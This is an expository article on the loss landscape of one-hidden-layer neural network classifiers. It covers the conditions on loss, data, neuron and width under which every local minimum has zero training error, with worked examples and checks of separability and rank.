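# When every local minimum of a small neural network classifier has zero training error

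## The claim and the terms it uses

A neural network classifier turns an input into a number, and the sign of that number is its prediction. Training adjusts the network's weights, usually by following derivatives downhill, to lower a loss that measures how badly the network does on labelled examples. The loss is not a convex function of the weights, so it can have many valleys, or local minima, and a method that only steps downhill may stop in one where some examples are still misclassified. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, date the study of this problem to the 1980s. Networks still often train well, and many researchers have conjectured that the local minima are all about equally good.

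A version of this conjecture is a theorem for some small networks. In *Understanding the Loss Surface of Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018) proved that every local minimum of the training loss classifies every training example correctly when the loss and neurons are suitable and the two classes either lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane or span different subspaces.

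### The network, its loss and its error

The network has one hidden layer. It takes a vector x with d coordinates and returns

f(x) = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x), with j running from 1 to M.

Each of the M terms is a neuron, which takes the dot product of x with its own weight vector wⱼ, applies a fixed function σ and multiplies the result by an output weight aⱼ. A common smooth choice for σ is the softplus, log(1 + e^z), which approximates the ReLU, max(0, z). For example, with one-dimensional inputs, a single softplus neuron with a₀ = −log 2 and a₁ = w₁ = 1 gives f(x) = log(1 + e^x) − log 2, which is positive for x > 0 and negative for x < 0. The formula has no offset inside σ, but appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input supplies one. Any condition on the data then applies to the longer vectors.

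The training set consists of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where the label yᵢ is +1 or −1. The training error is the fraction of examples whose label differs from the sign of the output, counting zero as positive. For example, if the outputs are 2, 0.3 and 0.5 and the labels are +1, +1 and −1, the training error is 1/3.

Derivatives are no help in lowering this share, because it stays constant under small weight changes except where an output crosses zero. Training therefore minimises the training loss

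L = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)),

where ℓ is a surrogate loss, a differentiable function that is never smaller than the 0-or-1 classification error. One example from Liang and colleagues' family of smooth hinge losses is ℓ(z) = max(0, z + 1)⁴. On the three outputs above it contributes 0, 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24 and 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06, so L ≈ 1.77. Zero training loss forces zero training error, since ℓ lies above the error everywhere. The converse fails: the second example is correct, but only narrowly, and still adds to the loss.

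### Critical points, minima and saddles

A network with two weights is enough to illustrate the remaining terms. It has one neuron with σ(z) = z and no a₀, and there is one training example, x = 1 with label +1. The output on this example is aw, so the squared loss is (1 − aw)². Sun and colleagues also use this toy problem.

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the loss is zero. Here the gradient is −2(1 − aw)·(w, a), which is zero at a = w = 0 and everywhere on the curve aw = 1.

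A local minimum is a setting that no sufficiently small change improves. The point (1, 1), where the loss is 0, is an example. The definition allows ties, so every point in the interior of a flat region counts as a local minimum, even if the loss there is high. This makes the claim harder to prove than it may look, because a single flat region with a misclassified training example refutes it.

A saddle point is a critical point that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. At the origin the loss is 1. Moving to (0.1, 0.1) lowers it to about 0.98, and moving to (0.1, −0.1) raises it to about 1.02.

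The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along its principal directions. At the origin its rows are (0, −2) and (−2, 0), with eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the loss curves up in one direction and down in another. At (1, 1) all four entries are 2, and the eigenvalues are 4 and 0.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent columns, and a matrix has full rank when that number is as large as its shape allows. The Hessian at the origin has full rank, 2. At (1, 1) it has rank 1, because the loss has zero curvature in the direction along the curve of minima.

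At a local minimum of a smooth loss, the gradient is zero and the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues. A point can meet both conditions without being a local minimum, as z = 0 does for z³. *Critical Point Finding with Newton-MR by Analogy to Computing Square Roots* (2019) treats the two conditions as sufficient in practice and defines a bad local minimum as a point that meets them with an unacceptably high loss. The theorems here depend on the exact definition of a local minimum, and Liang and colleagues use high-order Taylor expansions, so they require a loss with several continuous derivatives.

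In classification, "bad" can also mean, more narrowly, that a local minimum has non-zero training error although some other setting of the weights has none. A single ReLU can have such a minimum. Let x = 1 have the label −1, and let f(x) = a·max(0, wx). At w = −1 the output is zero, which counts as positive, so the example is misclassified. Small changes to a and w leave the output at zero. The setting a = −1, w = 1 classifies the example correctly.

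### Matching signs and matching values

Regression requires the network to satisfy f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every example, while classification requires only yᵢ f(xᵢ) > 0. Montanari and Zhong point out in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) that proofs about classification rely heavily on the slack in that inequality.

The network's n outputs form one point in n-dimensional space. Regression requires that point to equal the target, while classification only requires it to lie in the right orthant, the region where each coordinate has the right sign. A smooth network with fewer weights than examples can reach only a set of output points with zero volume, so it misses almost every regression target, but that set may still pass through the right orthant. For example, the softplus neuron above correctly classifies any number of inputs if those left of zero have negative labels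 and those right of zero have positive labels. It uses only three numbers, a₀, a₁ and w₁, even for a million such inputs, whereas fitting a million generic values exactly takes at least a million weights.

Liang and colleagues hope for zero training error without a very large network because the squared loss penalizes any difference between an output and its label, while a hinge-type loss is zero once the output has the right sign by a margin. In the toy problem, replacing (1 − aw)² with max(0, 1 − aw)⁴ expands the set of minima from the curve aw = 1 to the region aw ≥ 1. *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) contains a statistical counterpart. The best classifier depends only on whether the positive class has probability above one half, but training with the logistic loss captures more about the exact probability than the classifier needs.

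Fitting binary labels instead of real values does little to reduce the number of neurons needed when the labels have no structure. Take n points in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. By a 1988 result of Eric Baum, about n/d threshold neurons can produce any assignment of binary labels. In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) show that 4⌈n/d⌉ ReLUs can produce any real values. Both counts grow as n/d, so the large savings must come from regularity in the labels.

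The effect of regularity is easy to measure in one-dimensional data. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (Drabik, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies points on a line whose labels switch k times from left to right, with k at least 3. The simplest piecewise-linear function that classifies them all has k − 1 kinks, however many points there are, so 1,000 points with three switches need only two kinks. A piecewise-linear function with q kinks has 2q + 2 free parameters, so passing through 1,000 generic values takes at least 499 kinks.

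These counts concern what a network can represent. A guarantee about local minima may need more neurons, and the advantage of classification is then less consistent than the argument from signs suggests. For linearly separable classes, Liang and colleagues need only one neuron, however many examples there are. For classes in different subspaces, they need at least 2n/Δr neurons, where Δr is the number of dimensions that the two classes together span beyond the larger of them. Since Δr cannot exceed d/2, this is at least 4n/d. Soudry and Carmon (2016), in *No bad local minima*, need only n/d neurons for the squared loss, which matches values, though their theorem covers only minima at which the loss is differentiable, and its neurons carry random multiplicative noise. The subspace theorem requires fewer neurons than this value-matching theorem only in the special case of the quadratic neuron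 σ(z) = z², where any width above the dimension of the data is enough.

### Three matrices that may need full rank

The words "full rank" appear in most theorems of this kind, and they can refer to three different things.

- The samples of each class: Liang and colleagues require that, if the positive examples span r+ dimensions, any r+ of them are linearly independent with probability one, and likewise for the negative examples.
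- The hidden-layer outputs, or the output derivatives: the matrix of all values σ(wⱼ·xᵢ), or the matrix of derivatives of each f(xᵢ) with respect to each weight, has rank n, so that small weight changes can move the n outputs independently.
- The weight matrices: in a network with several hidden layers, Nguyen and Hein (2017), in *The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, require the later weight matrices to have full column rank, so that a non-zero error signal cannot cancel on its way back through them.

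Let G be the derivative matrix, whose i-th column holds the derivatives of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights, and let e be the vector of errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. The gradient of the squared loss is (2/n)Ge, so Ge = 0 at every critical point. If the n columns of G are independent, this implies e = 0. Therefore, as Sun and colleagues show, every critical point where G has full column rank fits the data exactly.

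The same step works for a smooth hinge loss. The gradient is then −(1/n)Gs, where sᵢ = yᵢ ℓ′(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)). If G has full rank, the gradient can be zero only if every slope ℓ′ is zero. A smooth hinge loss has zero slope only on examples classified correctly by at least the margin, so training error is zero.

The argument has two difficulties. G can have rank n only if the network has at least as many weights as examples, so the argument loses the saving in weights that classification seemed to offer. The rank also depends on the weights, so one has to know it at the point where training stops. Soudry and Carmon remove this second difficulty by proving that, for almost every dataset and noise draw, the rank is full at all weight settings simultaneously. Karhadkar, Murray and colleagues (2023), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks Have a Favorable Loss Landscape*, prove a weaker result for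 ordinary ReLUs. They show that most patterns of active and inactive neurons correspond to regions of weight space without bad local minima, but training may end in one of the other regions.

A condition on the samples depends only on the data, so one can check it before training, but it can still be severe. Nguyen and Hein also prove a theorem that requires all n inputs, each with a constant 1 appended, to be linearly independent. This limits n to at most d + 1, which they call a very strong restriction in practice.

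### Loss, data, neuron and wiring

Every theorem of this type specifies the loss, the data, the neuron and the wiring, meaning the number of neurons and how they connect. A result for one combination does not carry over to another without a new proof. Recent work is just as specific. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) settles, for a range of angles, Yuandong Tian's 2017 conjecture about only two neurons, which learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network of the same size.

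| Theorem | Loss | Data | Neuron | Wiring | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, separable classes | Smooth hinge | Linearly separable | Increasing, twice differentiable | One hidden layer, M ≥ 1, alone or added to another network | Zero training error at every local minimum |
| Liang and colleagues, subspaces | Smooth hinge | Classes in different subspaces | Analytic, strictly convex | As above, with M ≥ 2·max(n/Δr, r+, r−) | Zero training error at every local minimum |
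| Soudry and Carmon | Squared | Almost any | Leaky ReLU with noise | One hidden layer, M ≥ n/d | Zero loss at every differentiable local minimum |
| *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* | Squared, averaged over all inputs | Gaussian inputs, two-neuron teacher at an angle of at most 90° | ReLU | Two neurons | Every local minimum with both weight vectors non-zero is global |
| Drabik and colleagues | Size of the weights, with every example correct by a margin | Points on a line, at least three label switches | ReLU | One hidden layer plus a free linear term | Every point that passes the first-order test is a global optimum |

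The last row shows how much the wiring can matter. Drabik and colleagues take four points, at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with alternating labels. Without the free linear term, the landscape has plateaus at the values 11 and 7 that satisfy the first-order test for a constrained optimum, although the true optimum is 6. Adding the term removes the plateaus and leaves the optimum at 6. The problem admits only networks that classify every example correctly, so the theorem concerns the size of the weights and does not rule out a local minimum with misclassified examples.

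### Test error and convergence

Zero training error concerns only the n examples in the training set. Liang and colleagues restrict their paper to training performance, which is reasonable because a large enough network can fit purely random labels, as Montanari and Zhong note, and then there is nothing to predict on new inputs. *Achieving Small Test Error in Mildly Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2021), a later paper by three of the same researchers, bounds the test error at local minima, but for a loss with an explicit regularization term.

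The claim also doesn't cover whether training reaches a local minimum. Sun and colleagues divide the difference between the final loss and the lowest possible loss into two parts. The first is the difference between the loss when training stopped and the loss it would have reached in unlimited time, and the second is the difference between that limit and the global minimum. A theorem about local minima can remove only the second part, and only if training converges to a limit that is a local minimum. Classical convergence results for gradient descent do not guarantee this. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) explains that a typical result shows only that every limit point is a critical point, which allows for several limit points, or for none if the weights grow without bound.

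The claim also holds when there are no local minima. Liang and colleagues prove that if the logistic loss, log(1 + e^z), replaces the smooth hinge in their subspace theorem, every critical point is a saddle.

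## Choosing the loss function

A proof that every local minimum has zero training error must use the derivatives of the loss at the minimum to show that the network's outputs have the correct signs. A smooth hinge loss allows this step, but the squared loss and the logistic loss do not, for different reasons.

### Bound, smoothness and margin

Liang and colleagues place three requirements on the loss ℓ(z), where z = −y f(x) is negative when the network's output has the right sign and positive when it has the wrong one.

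- Bound: ℓ(z) is at least 1 for z ≥ 0 and at least 0 elsewhere, as for any surrogate loss.
- Smoothness: ℓ has continuous derivatives up to order p. The theorem for separable classes needs p ≥ 3, and the theorem for classes in different subspaces needs p ≥ 6.
- Margin: ℓ never decreases, and for some z₀ > 0 its slope ℓ′(z) is zero exactly when z ≤ −z₀.

One suitable loss is the polynomial hinge, max(z + 1, 0)^(p+1). It is at least 1 for z ≥ 0 and never negative, so it bounds the 0–1 loss from above. Its k-th derivative is a constant times max(z + 1, 0)^(p+1−k), which is continuous for k ≤ p. The derivative of order p + 1 jumps from 0 to (p + 1)! at z = −1. The slope, (p + 1)·max(z + 1, 0)^p, is zero exactly when z ≤ −1, so z₀ = 1. The fourth power (p = 3) is smooth enough for the separable theorem, but the subspace theorem requires at least the seventh power. The ordinary hinge, max(z + 1,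 0), is not smooth enough for either theorem because it has a kink at z = −1.

By the margin requirement, ℓ′(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) = 0 means yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ z₀ > 0, so each proof in the following sections works by showing that the slope is zero on every example. At a critical point, the derivative with respect to the offset a₀ is zero, so the slopes of the positive examples have the same sum as those of the negative examples. Since no slope is negative, it is enough to prove that the slopes are zero on one class.

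The loss need not be convex. For example, if h is the polynomial hinge, then 2h/(1 + h) meets all three requirements, because it equals 1 at z = 0, has as many continuous derivatives as h, and has slope 2h′/(1 + h)², which is zero exactly where h′ is. But it never exceeds 2, so it cannot be convex. Both theorems still apply, because their proofs use only the sign of ℓ′ and choose weight changes for which the terms in ℓ″ cancel or are negligible. Some of Liang and colleagues' counterexamples do use convexity, to bound the loss from below by its tangent.

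| Loss | Never below the 0-or-1 error | Continuous derivatives | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial hinge, max(z + 1, 0)^(p+1) | Yes | Up to order p | Zero exactly for z ≤ −1 |
| Squared hinge, max(z + 1, 0)² | Yes | First order only | Zero exactly for z ≤ −1 |
| Squared, (1 + z)² | Yes | All orders | Zero only at z = −1, negative below it |
| Logistic, log₂(1 + e^z) | Yes | All orders | Positive everywhere |

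The logistic loss needs the base-2 logarithm to meet the bound, since the natural logarithm gives only 0.69 at z = 0. The base does not affect the critical points.

### Global minima under squared loss

A loss is unsuitable, even without bad local minima, if its global minimum misclassifies examples that the network could classify correctly. Liang and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with their losses. Suppose some weights classify every example correctly. Shifting a₀ can place the decision threshold strictly between the outputs of the two classes. Multiplying a₀ and the output weights by a large enough number then moves every example past the margin, where ℓ takes its lowest value. Every global minimum must therefore also put every example past the margin, and so classify it correctly.

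The paper also states that the lowest training loss is then zero. This requires the further assumption that ℓ is zero beyond the margin. For example, h + 1 meets the three requirements but has minimum 1. The conclusion about training error holds with or without this assumption.

For labels of ±1, the squared loss (f(x) − y)² equals (1 − y f(x))², so it penalizes an output of 3 on a positive example as much as an output of −1. Liang and colleagues show the consequence with a linear model, f(x) = ax + b, on one-dimensional data. Positive and negative examples are equally likely. The positive examples are all at x = 5/4, and the negative examples are spread uniformly over [0, 1], so any threshold between 1 and 5/4 separates the classes.

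The least-squares line has slope a = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) and passes through the point (E[X], E[Y]). The quantities are:

- E[Y] = 0, because the classes are equally likely.
- E[X] = ½·(5/4) + ½·(1/2) = 7/8.
- Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] = ½·(5/4) − ½·(1/2) = 3/8. (The paper prints 1, which does not affect the threshold.)
- Var(X) = 91/96 − 49/64 = 35/192.

The slope is therefore 72/35, about 2.06, and the fitted line is f(x) = (72/35)(x − 7/8). It crosses zero at the overall mean, 7/8, so negative examples between 7/8 and 1 are misclassified. These make up 1/8 of the negative class, or 1/16 of the total probability.

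The line's expected squared loss is 8/35, about 0.23. No line that separates the classes has an expected squared loss below 11/38, about 0.29. The line 8x − 9 separates them, with outputs of at most −1 on the negative examples and exactly 1 on the positive ones, so its polynomial hinge loss is zero. Its squared loss is about 10.7, all of it from negative examples whose outputs are below −1.

The same thing happens on finite training sets that meet every condition of the separable theorem except the one on the loss. One such set has equal numbers of examples at four points, with negative examples at x = 0 and 1 and positive examples at x = 1.1 and 1.2. With a network of linear neurons, σ(z) = z, least squares again puts the threshold at the mean of the inputs, 0.825, and misclassifies every example at x = 1, a quarter of the set.

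Liang and colleagues correctly conclude that the subspace theorem fails for squared loss, but their calculation leaves out a term and their counterexample does not work. It uses quadratic neurons, with positive examples at (1, 0) and (½, 0) and negative examples at (0, 1) and (0, ½), all equally frequent. The least-squares fit is (20/17)(x₁² − x₂²), which classifies all four points correctly. Uneven frequencies repair the counterexample. With one example at each of the first three points and four at (0, ½), the fit is (−6 + 20x₁² − 8x₂²)/11. Its output at the positive point (½, 0) is −1/11, so every global minimum misclassifies one example in seven, although x₁² − x₂² classifies them all correctly.

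These examples show that separable data alone does not guarantee zero training error at the minima of squared loss, but squared loss may still train good classifiers in practice. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) uses it, citing experiments by Hui and Belkin that suggest it may perform as well as cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, or better.

### Local minima of a single neuron

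In the 1980s researchers mostly trained classifiers by applying squared error to the output of a sigmoid, an increasing function that levels off on both sides, such as tanh. Many researchers believed, by analogy with linear least squares, that a network without hidden neurons could not have bad local minima. In *Gradient descent fails to separate*, Brady, Raghavan and Slawny (1988) gave examples of separable classes that the minimum of the squared error does not separate. Their longer paper, *Back propagation fails to separate where perceptrons succeed* (Brady, Raghavan and Slawny, 1989), added a set of four two-dimensional vectors for which a single-layer network has local minima that gradient descent reaches from a large region of starting weights. The perceptron rule, an older procedure that updates the weights only after mistakes, would separate the classes in all their examples.

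Those constructions use real-valued inputs. Sontag and Sussmann (1989), in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, built one with inputs and targets of ±1 only. The network is a single unit, tanh(w·x), with five weights. All 125 training instances have target 1, and they consist of 11 distinct vectors:

- Five vectors, each with three entries of +1 and two of −1, occur 15 times each.
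- The negatives of those five occur once each.
- The eleventh vector, which the proof takes with all five entries equal to −1, occurs 45 times.

Because tanh is odd, flipping the signs of both an input and its target doesn't change the error. We can therefore choose the signs so that the first entry of every input is 1. The weight on that entry then acts as a threshold, so the example has four weights and a threshold.

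If v is one of the five vectors and t = tanh(w·v), the 16 instances at v and −v have a total error of 15(1 − t)² + (1 + t)². This is lowest at t = 7/8, where w·v = ½ ln 15 ≈ 1.35. Setting all five weights to this value minimizes the error for all five vectors, giving a total of 18.75. The other 45 instances then have w·x ≈ −6.8 and an output of almost exactly −1, so each has an error of about 4, or 180 in all. But tanh is so flat there that their combined gradient for each weight has a magnitude of only about 0.001, too small to move the weights far from the minimum for the other 80 instances. A local minimum therefore lies very close to this point, with a total error of about 199.

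Much better weights exist. At zero weights, every output is 0 and the total is 125. At w = (2, 2, 2, −4, −4), the total is about 19.6 and the unit misclassifies 5 instances, compared with 50 at the local minimum.

Sontag and Sussmann attribute the effect to the shape of the individual terms. A sum of convex functions is convex, however far apart their minima lie, but a sigmoid inside a square gives a non-convex term, and each such term can produce a separate local minimum in the sum. Their example shows that a local minimum need not be global. This one is not bad in the narrower sense, though, because the data are not separable, since no weight vector gives both v and −v a positive output.

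Auer, Herbster and Warmuth use the same flatness to derive the result in the title of *Exponentially many local minima for single neurons*. They pair squared error with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and allow targets between 0 and 1. In one dimension, take the examples (10, 0.55) and (0.7, 0.25), each an input followed by its target. The first fits exactly at weight w ≈ 0.02 and the second at w ≈ −1.57. Near −1.57 the first example's output is almost 0 and hardly changes with w, so the total error also has a local minimum there, with a value of 0.30. The other minimum, near 0.01, has a total error of 0.06.

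Adding an example with a much larger input creates another minimum at a weight even closer to zero without removing the old ones, so n examples can produce n minima. Auer and colleagues extend this to d dimensions by putting n/d examples on each axis. The error is then a sum of functions of one weight each, and every combination of their minima is a local minimum. This gives ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, or 25 for ten examples in two dimensions.

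These are worst cases, and Auer and colleagues leave open whether so many local minima occur with natural data. They prove that every local minimum is global if some weight vector fits every target exactly. A separable set with targets of exactly 0 and 1 does not meet this condition, because the logistic function never reaches either value. For typical data, *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (2016) shows that the squared error of a sigmoid unit has a unique local minimum inside a ball around the origin, provided the examples come from a suitable statistical model and are numerous enough relative to the dimension.

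Flat regions also slow training where there is no local minimum. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) compares squared loss with cross-entropy for a classifier that outputs probabilities for K classes. The equation for learning a class has an extra factor under squared loss, K/(K − 1)·p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. At the uniform starting point, p = 1/K, this factor is 1/K, so with 1,000 classes learning starts a thousand times more slowly than under cross-entropy.

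### Removing the charge for overshooting

*Back propagation separates where perceptrons do* (Sontag and Sussmann, 1991) proves that a small change to the squared error removes all non-global local minima when the data are separable and the network has no hidden neurons. The changed error, which Sontag and Sussmann call a threshold-LMS (least mean squares) criterion, is zero for any output beyond its target. Under the same conditions, continuous gradient descent on this error reaches separating weights in finite time from any starting point. If the data are not separable, non-global minima can return when the output passes through a sigmoid. With a linear output, the criterion is the squared hinge, which is convex in the weights and has no such minima on any data.

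Wittner and Denker (1988), in *Strategies for Teaching Layered Networks Classification Tasks*, had already stated general conditions on the loss. They too begin with failures of squared error on separable data. If the unit can reach the target, many similar examples can hold the weights near values that give those examples the target output, and a single example that needs different weights cannot move them far. If the target is above the unit's range, the slope can shrink faster on a badly misclassified example than on a correct one, and gradient descent never separates the classes from some starting weights.

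In the notation used here, their conditions are that ℓ′ is never negative, that ℓ′(z) is at least some ε > 0 for all z ≥ 0, and that ℓ is bounded below. Gradient descent on a linear unit f(x) = w·x then separates any separable training set. The proof is short:

1. Let w* be a separating vector, and let A > 0 be the smallest value of w*·(yᵢxᵢ).
2. On the summed loss, continuous gradient descent moves the weights with velocity Σᵢ ℓ′(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) yᵢxᵢ. While it misclassifies at least one example, the component of this velocity along w* is at least εA/|w*|.
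3. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed, which is at least (εA/|w*|)².
4. A loss that is bounded below cannot fall at that rate forever, so at some finite time every example is correct.

The polynomial hinge meets these conditions, with ε = p + 1. The logistic loss also meets them, since its slope is at least ½ for z ≥ 0 when it uses the natural logarithm. The bounded loss 2h/(1 + h) does not, because its slope tends to zero as z grows. Liang and colleagues' theorems still apply to it, since they concern only the points where training could settle, but training may take very long to correct a badly misclassified example.

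Wittner and Denker thought it "probably impossible" to prove anything similar for networks with hidden units, because saturated upper units can leave the lower layers with almost no error signal. Liang and colleagues' theorems for hidden layers do not contradict this, because they do not show that gradient descent reaches a local minimum.

### Logistic loss has no minimum to reach

Cross-entropy has become more or less the standard loss for training networks, according to the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025). For two classes it is the logistic loss, which also solves the problem of multiple minima for a single logistic neuron. Auer and colleagues show that every increasing, differentiable output function has a "matching" loss that makes a single neuron's training loss convex in the weights. The logistic loss matches the logistic function, but adding a hidden layer makes the training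 loss non-convex.

The logistic loss meets the bound and smoothness requirements and fails the margin requirement. With the natural logarithm its slope is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is positive even for examples that are correct by a wide margin. Liang and colleagues deduce that every critical point has non-zero training error if the data contain both classes. The argument needs only the output layer. Write sᵢ for the slope ℓ′(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)). At a critical point the derivatives with respect to a₀ and every output weight aⱼ are zero:

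Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ = 0 and Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ) = 0 for each j.

Multiplying these equations by a₀ and aⱼ and adding them gives

Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 0.

If every example were classified correctly, no term would be negative, and the terms for the negative class would be strictly positive because the network's outputs for those examples are below zero. The sum therefore could not be zero. A smooth hinge loss avoids this contradiction because every sᵢ can be zero.

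Any local minimum of the logistic loss must misclassify something, so the best possible theorem is that there are none. Liang and colleagues' saddle result proves this under the subspace conditions. Their argument for the smooth hinge shows that the slopes are zero at a local minimum. Logistic slopes are never zero, so a local minimum cannot exist. A critical point cannot be a local maximum either, since the loss is strictly convex in a₀, so every critical point is a saddle. For linearly separable data, they state that every local minimum has zero training error, but they prove this by showing that no local minimum exists.

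A dataset with two examples shows this. Let x = 1 have the label +1 and x = −1 the label −1, and let f(x) = a₀ + awx. The only critical point is a₀ = a = w = 0, where the output is zero on both examples and the negative one is misclassified. Raising both a and w from zero lowers the loss, while giving them opposite signs raises it, so this point is a saddle. Any setting with a₀ = 0 and aw > 0 classifies both examples correctly, but doubling a lowers the loss further, so the weights can grow without bound.

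Liang and colleagues say their subspace theorem fails for the logistic loss. The statement "every local minimum has zero training error" is still true, but only vacuously, because there are no local minima at which training could end. The theorem still serves its purpose, which was to rule out weights that misclassify examples and that no small change can improve. Under the logistic loss, some small change to the weights always lowers the loss, whether or not the network misclassifies any examples.

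Instead of a final point, one can use the value of the loss to show that training error is zero. Training error is a multiple of 1/n and never exceeds a surrogate loss such as the base-2 logistic loss, so a base-2 logistic loss below 1/n guarantees that every example is classified correctly. For 1,000 examples, the threshold is 0.001, or about 0.0007 with the natural logarithm. If the network can classify every example correctly, the same shifting and scaling as before gives weights with a loss below this threshold. The absence of local minima does not prove that training finds such weights.

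A penalty on the size of the weights restores minima, because the total loss then rises as the weights grow. Drabik and colleagues prove a counterpart of their global-optimality theorem for this penalized loss in ReLU networks on one-dimensional data. But the minima can have nonzero training error. In the two-example network, adding (λ/2)(a² + w²) to the average natural-log loss gives a total of approximately log 2 − aw/2 + (λ/2)(a² + w²) near the origin, with a₀ = 0. The origin is still a saddle for λ below ½, but for λ above ½ it is a local minimum that misclassifies the negative example.

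## Checking the geometry and rank of the data

Citing either of Liang and colleagues' theorems requires checking that the training data meet its conditions. The theorem for separable classes requires one test, which a standard solver can perform, while the theorem for classes in different subspaces requires several, which real data rarely pass exactly.

### Linear separability

Liang and colleagues require a vector w with y(w·x) > 0 for every example. They put this condition on the distribution, but the proof uses it only on the training examples, so it is enough to test the training set. A linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, does this by looking for a w with

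yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i.

We only need to check whether some w satisfies yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every i, with no objective to minimize. Using "≥ 1" instead of "> 0" doesn't rule out any separable dataset, because dividing a separating w by the smallest of the values yᵢ(w·xᵢ) gives a solution.

The hyperplane w·x = 0 passes through the origin, so the condition excludes data that can be separated only with an offset. For example, with positive examples at x = 2 and x = 3 and a negative one at x = 1, a single weight w would have to satisfy both 2w > 0 and w < 0, which is impossible. Appending a constant 1 turns the inputs into (2, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 1), and w = (2, −3) then gives 1, 3 and −1. The network must also receive these longer vectors, because the output offset a₀ does not replace the appended 1.

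If the program has no solution, linear programming duality gives a short proof of this: weights λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero, with Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ = 0. When the inputs include the constant coordinate, some weighted average of the positive examples then equals some weighted average of the negative ones, so no hyperplane can separate the two classes. Other methods are less conclusive. The perceptron rule stops if the classes are separable, but a run that has not yet stopped does not show that they are inseparable. A support vector machine with a large penalty on mistakes may return an imperfect separator even when a perfect one exists.

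Hajnal (2026), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, ran the linear program with an offset on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. In the training set of 60,000 images, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are separable. The seven exceptions are 2 and 3, 2 and 8, 3 and 5, 3 and 8, 4 and 9, 5 and 8, and 7 and 9. No digit is separable from the other nine together. Testing a pair took 6 to 25 seconds on an ordinary processor, and testing one digit against the rest took 89 to 209 seconds.

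The separable theorem therefore covers a network with a single softplus neuron that learns to distinguish 0 from 1, but not one that learns to distinguish 4 from 9. Separability also depends on the size of the sample. In the 10,000 test images, all 45 pairs of digits are separable, and seven of the ten digits are separable from the rest. Adding examples can make separable classes inseparable, so the check has to use the full training set.

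### The dimensions r+, r−, r and Δr

The subspace theorem depends on how many dimensions each class spans. The columns of the matrix X+ are the positive examples, and the columns of X− are the negative examples. The ranks of X+ and X− are r+ and r−, and r is the rank of the two matrices placed side by side. The difference Δr = r − max(r+, r−) is positive only if each class spans directions that the other does not. The rank of a matrix equals the number of its non-zero singular values, which are the lengths of the semi-axes of the ellipsoid it maps the unit ball to.

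Here is an example with six points in four dimensions:

- Positive: (2, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 2, 0, 0) and (−1, −1, 0, 0).
- Negative: (0, 2, −1, 0), (0, −1, 2, 0) and (0, −1, −1, 0).

| Matrix | Non-zero singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 3, 1.73 | r+ = 2 |
| Negative examples | 3, 1.73 | r− = 2 |
| All examples | 3.77, 2.45, 1.95 | r = 3 |

Here Δr = 3 − 2 = 1, so the subspace theorem requires at least 2·max(6/1, 2, 2) = 12 neurons. The classes are not linearly separable, with or without an offset, because each class has its mean at the origin. The separable theorem does not apply to these data, so the subspace theorem is the one to try.

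The singular values used to find the rank should come from the inputs exactly as the network receives them. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most, usually subtracts the mean first, and this can change the rank by one. Rounding errors also turn zeros into tiny positive numbers, so *Dimension reduction*, a chapter of an online textbook on numerical computing, counts only the singular values that exceed about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ times the largest one. This factor is ten times machine precision.

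The rank remains unstable even when it is computed with a threshold. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) says that the rank of a matrix is very difficult to establish in numerical experiments because small perturbations change it, and measures the sum of the eigenvalues instead. That sum cannot replace the rank here, because the theorem needs a direction in which every example of one class has a component of exactly zero. When the inputs are integers, such as raw pixel values, exact arithmetic can settle doubtful cases.

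### What the full-rank condition forbids

The full-rank condition on the samples requires any r+ positive or r− negative examples to be linearly independent. Equivalently, and in a form easier to compare with data, no subspace of lower dimension than the class subspace may contain examples of that class with positive probability. If such a subspace contains a positive example with probability p > 0, then r+ draws all land in it with probability p to the power r+, which makes them linearly dependent. If there is no such subspace, each new draw almost surely lies outside the span of the earlier ones until there are r+ of them.

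The condition thus excludes a class with some of its examples in a plane and the rest extending into a third dimension, whether the plane contains 90% of the examples or 1%.

When the class subspace has two or more dimensions, the condition also excludes repeated points. A point that occurs with positive probability lies on a line through the origin, which is a smaller subspace, so a distribution with point masses strictly violates the condition. If the class subspace is itself a line, repeated points are allowed and only the zero vector is forbidden. This is the case in the XOR problem, where the positive examples (1, 1) and (−1, −1) lie on one diagonal and the negative examples (1, −1) and (−1, 1) lie on the other. Here r+ = r− = 1, r = 2 and Δr = 1. The subspace theorem covers these four points with eight neurons, although no line separates the two classes.

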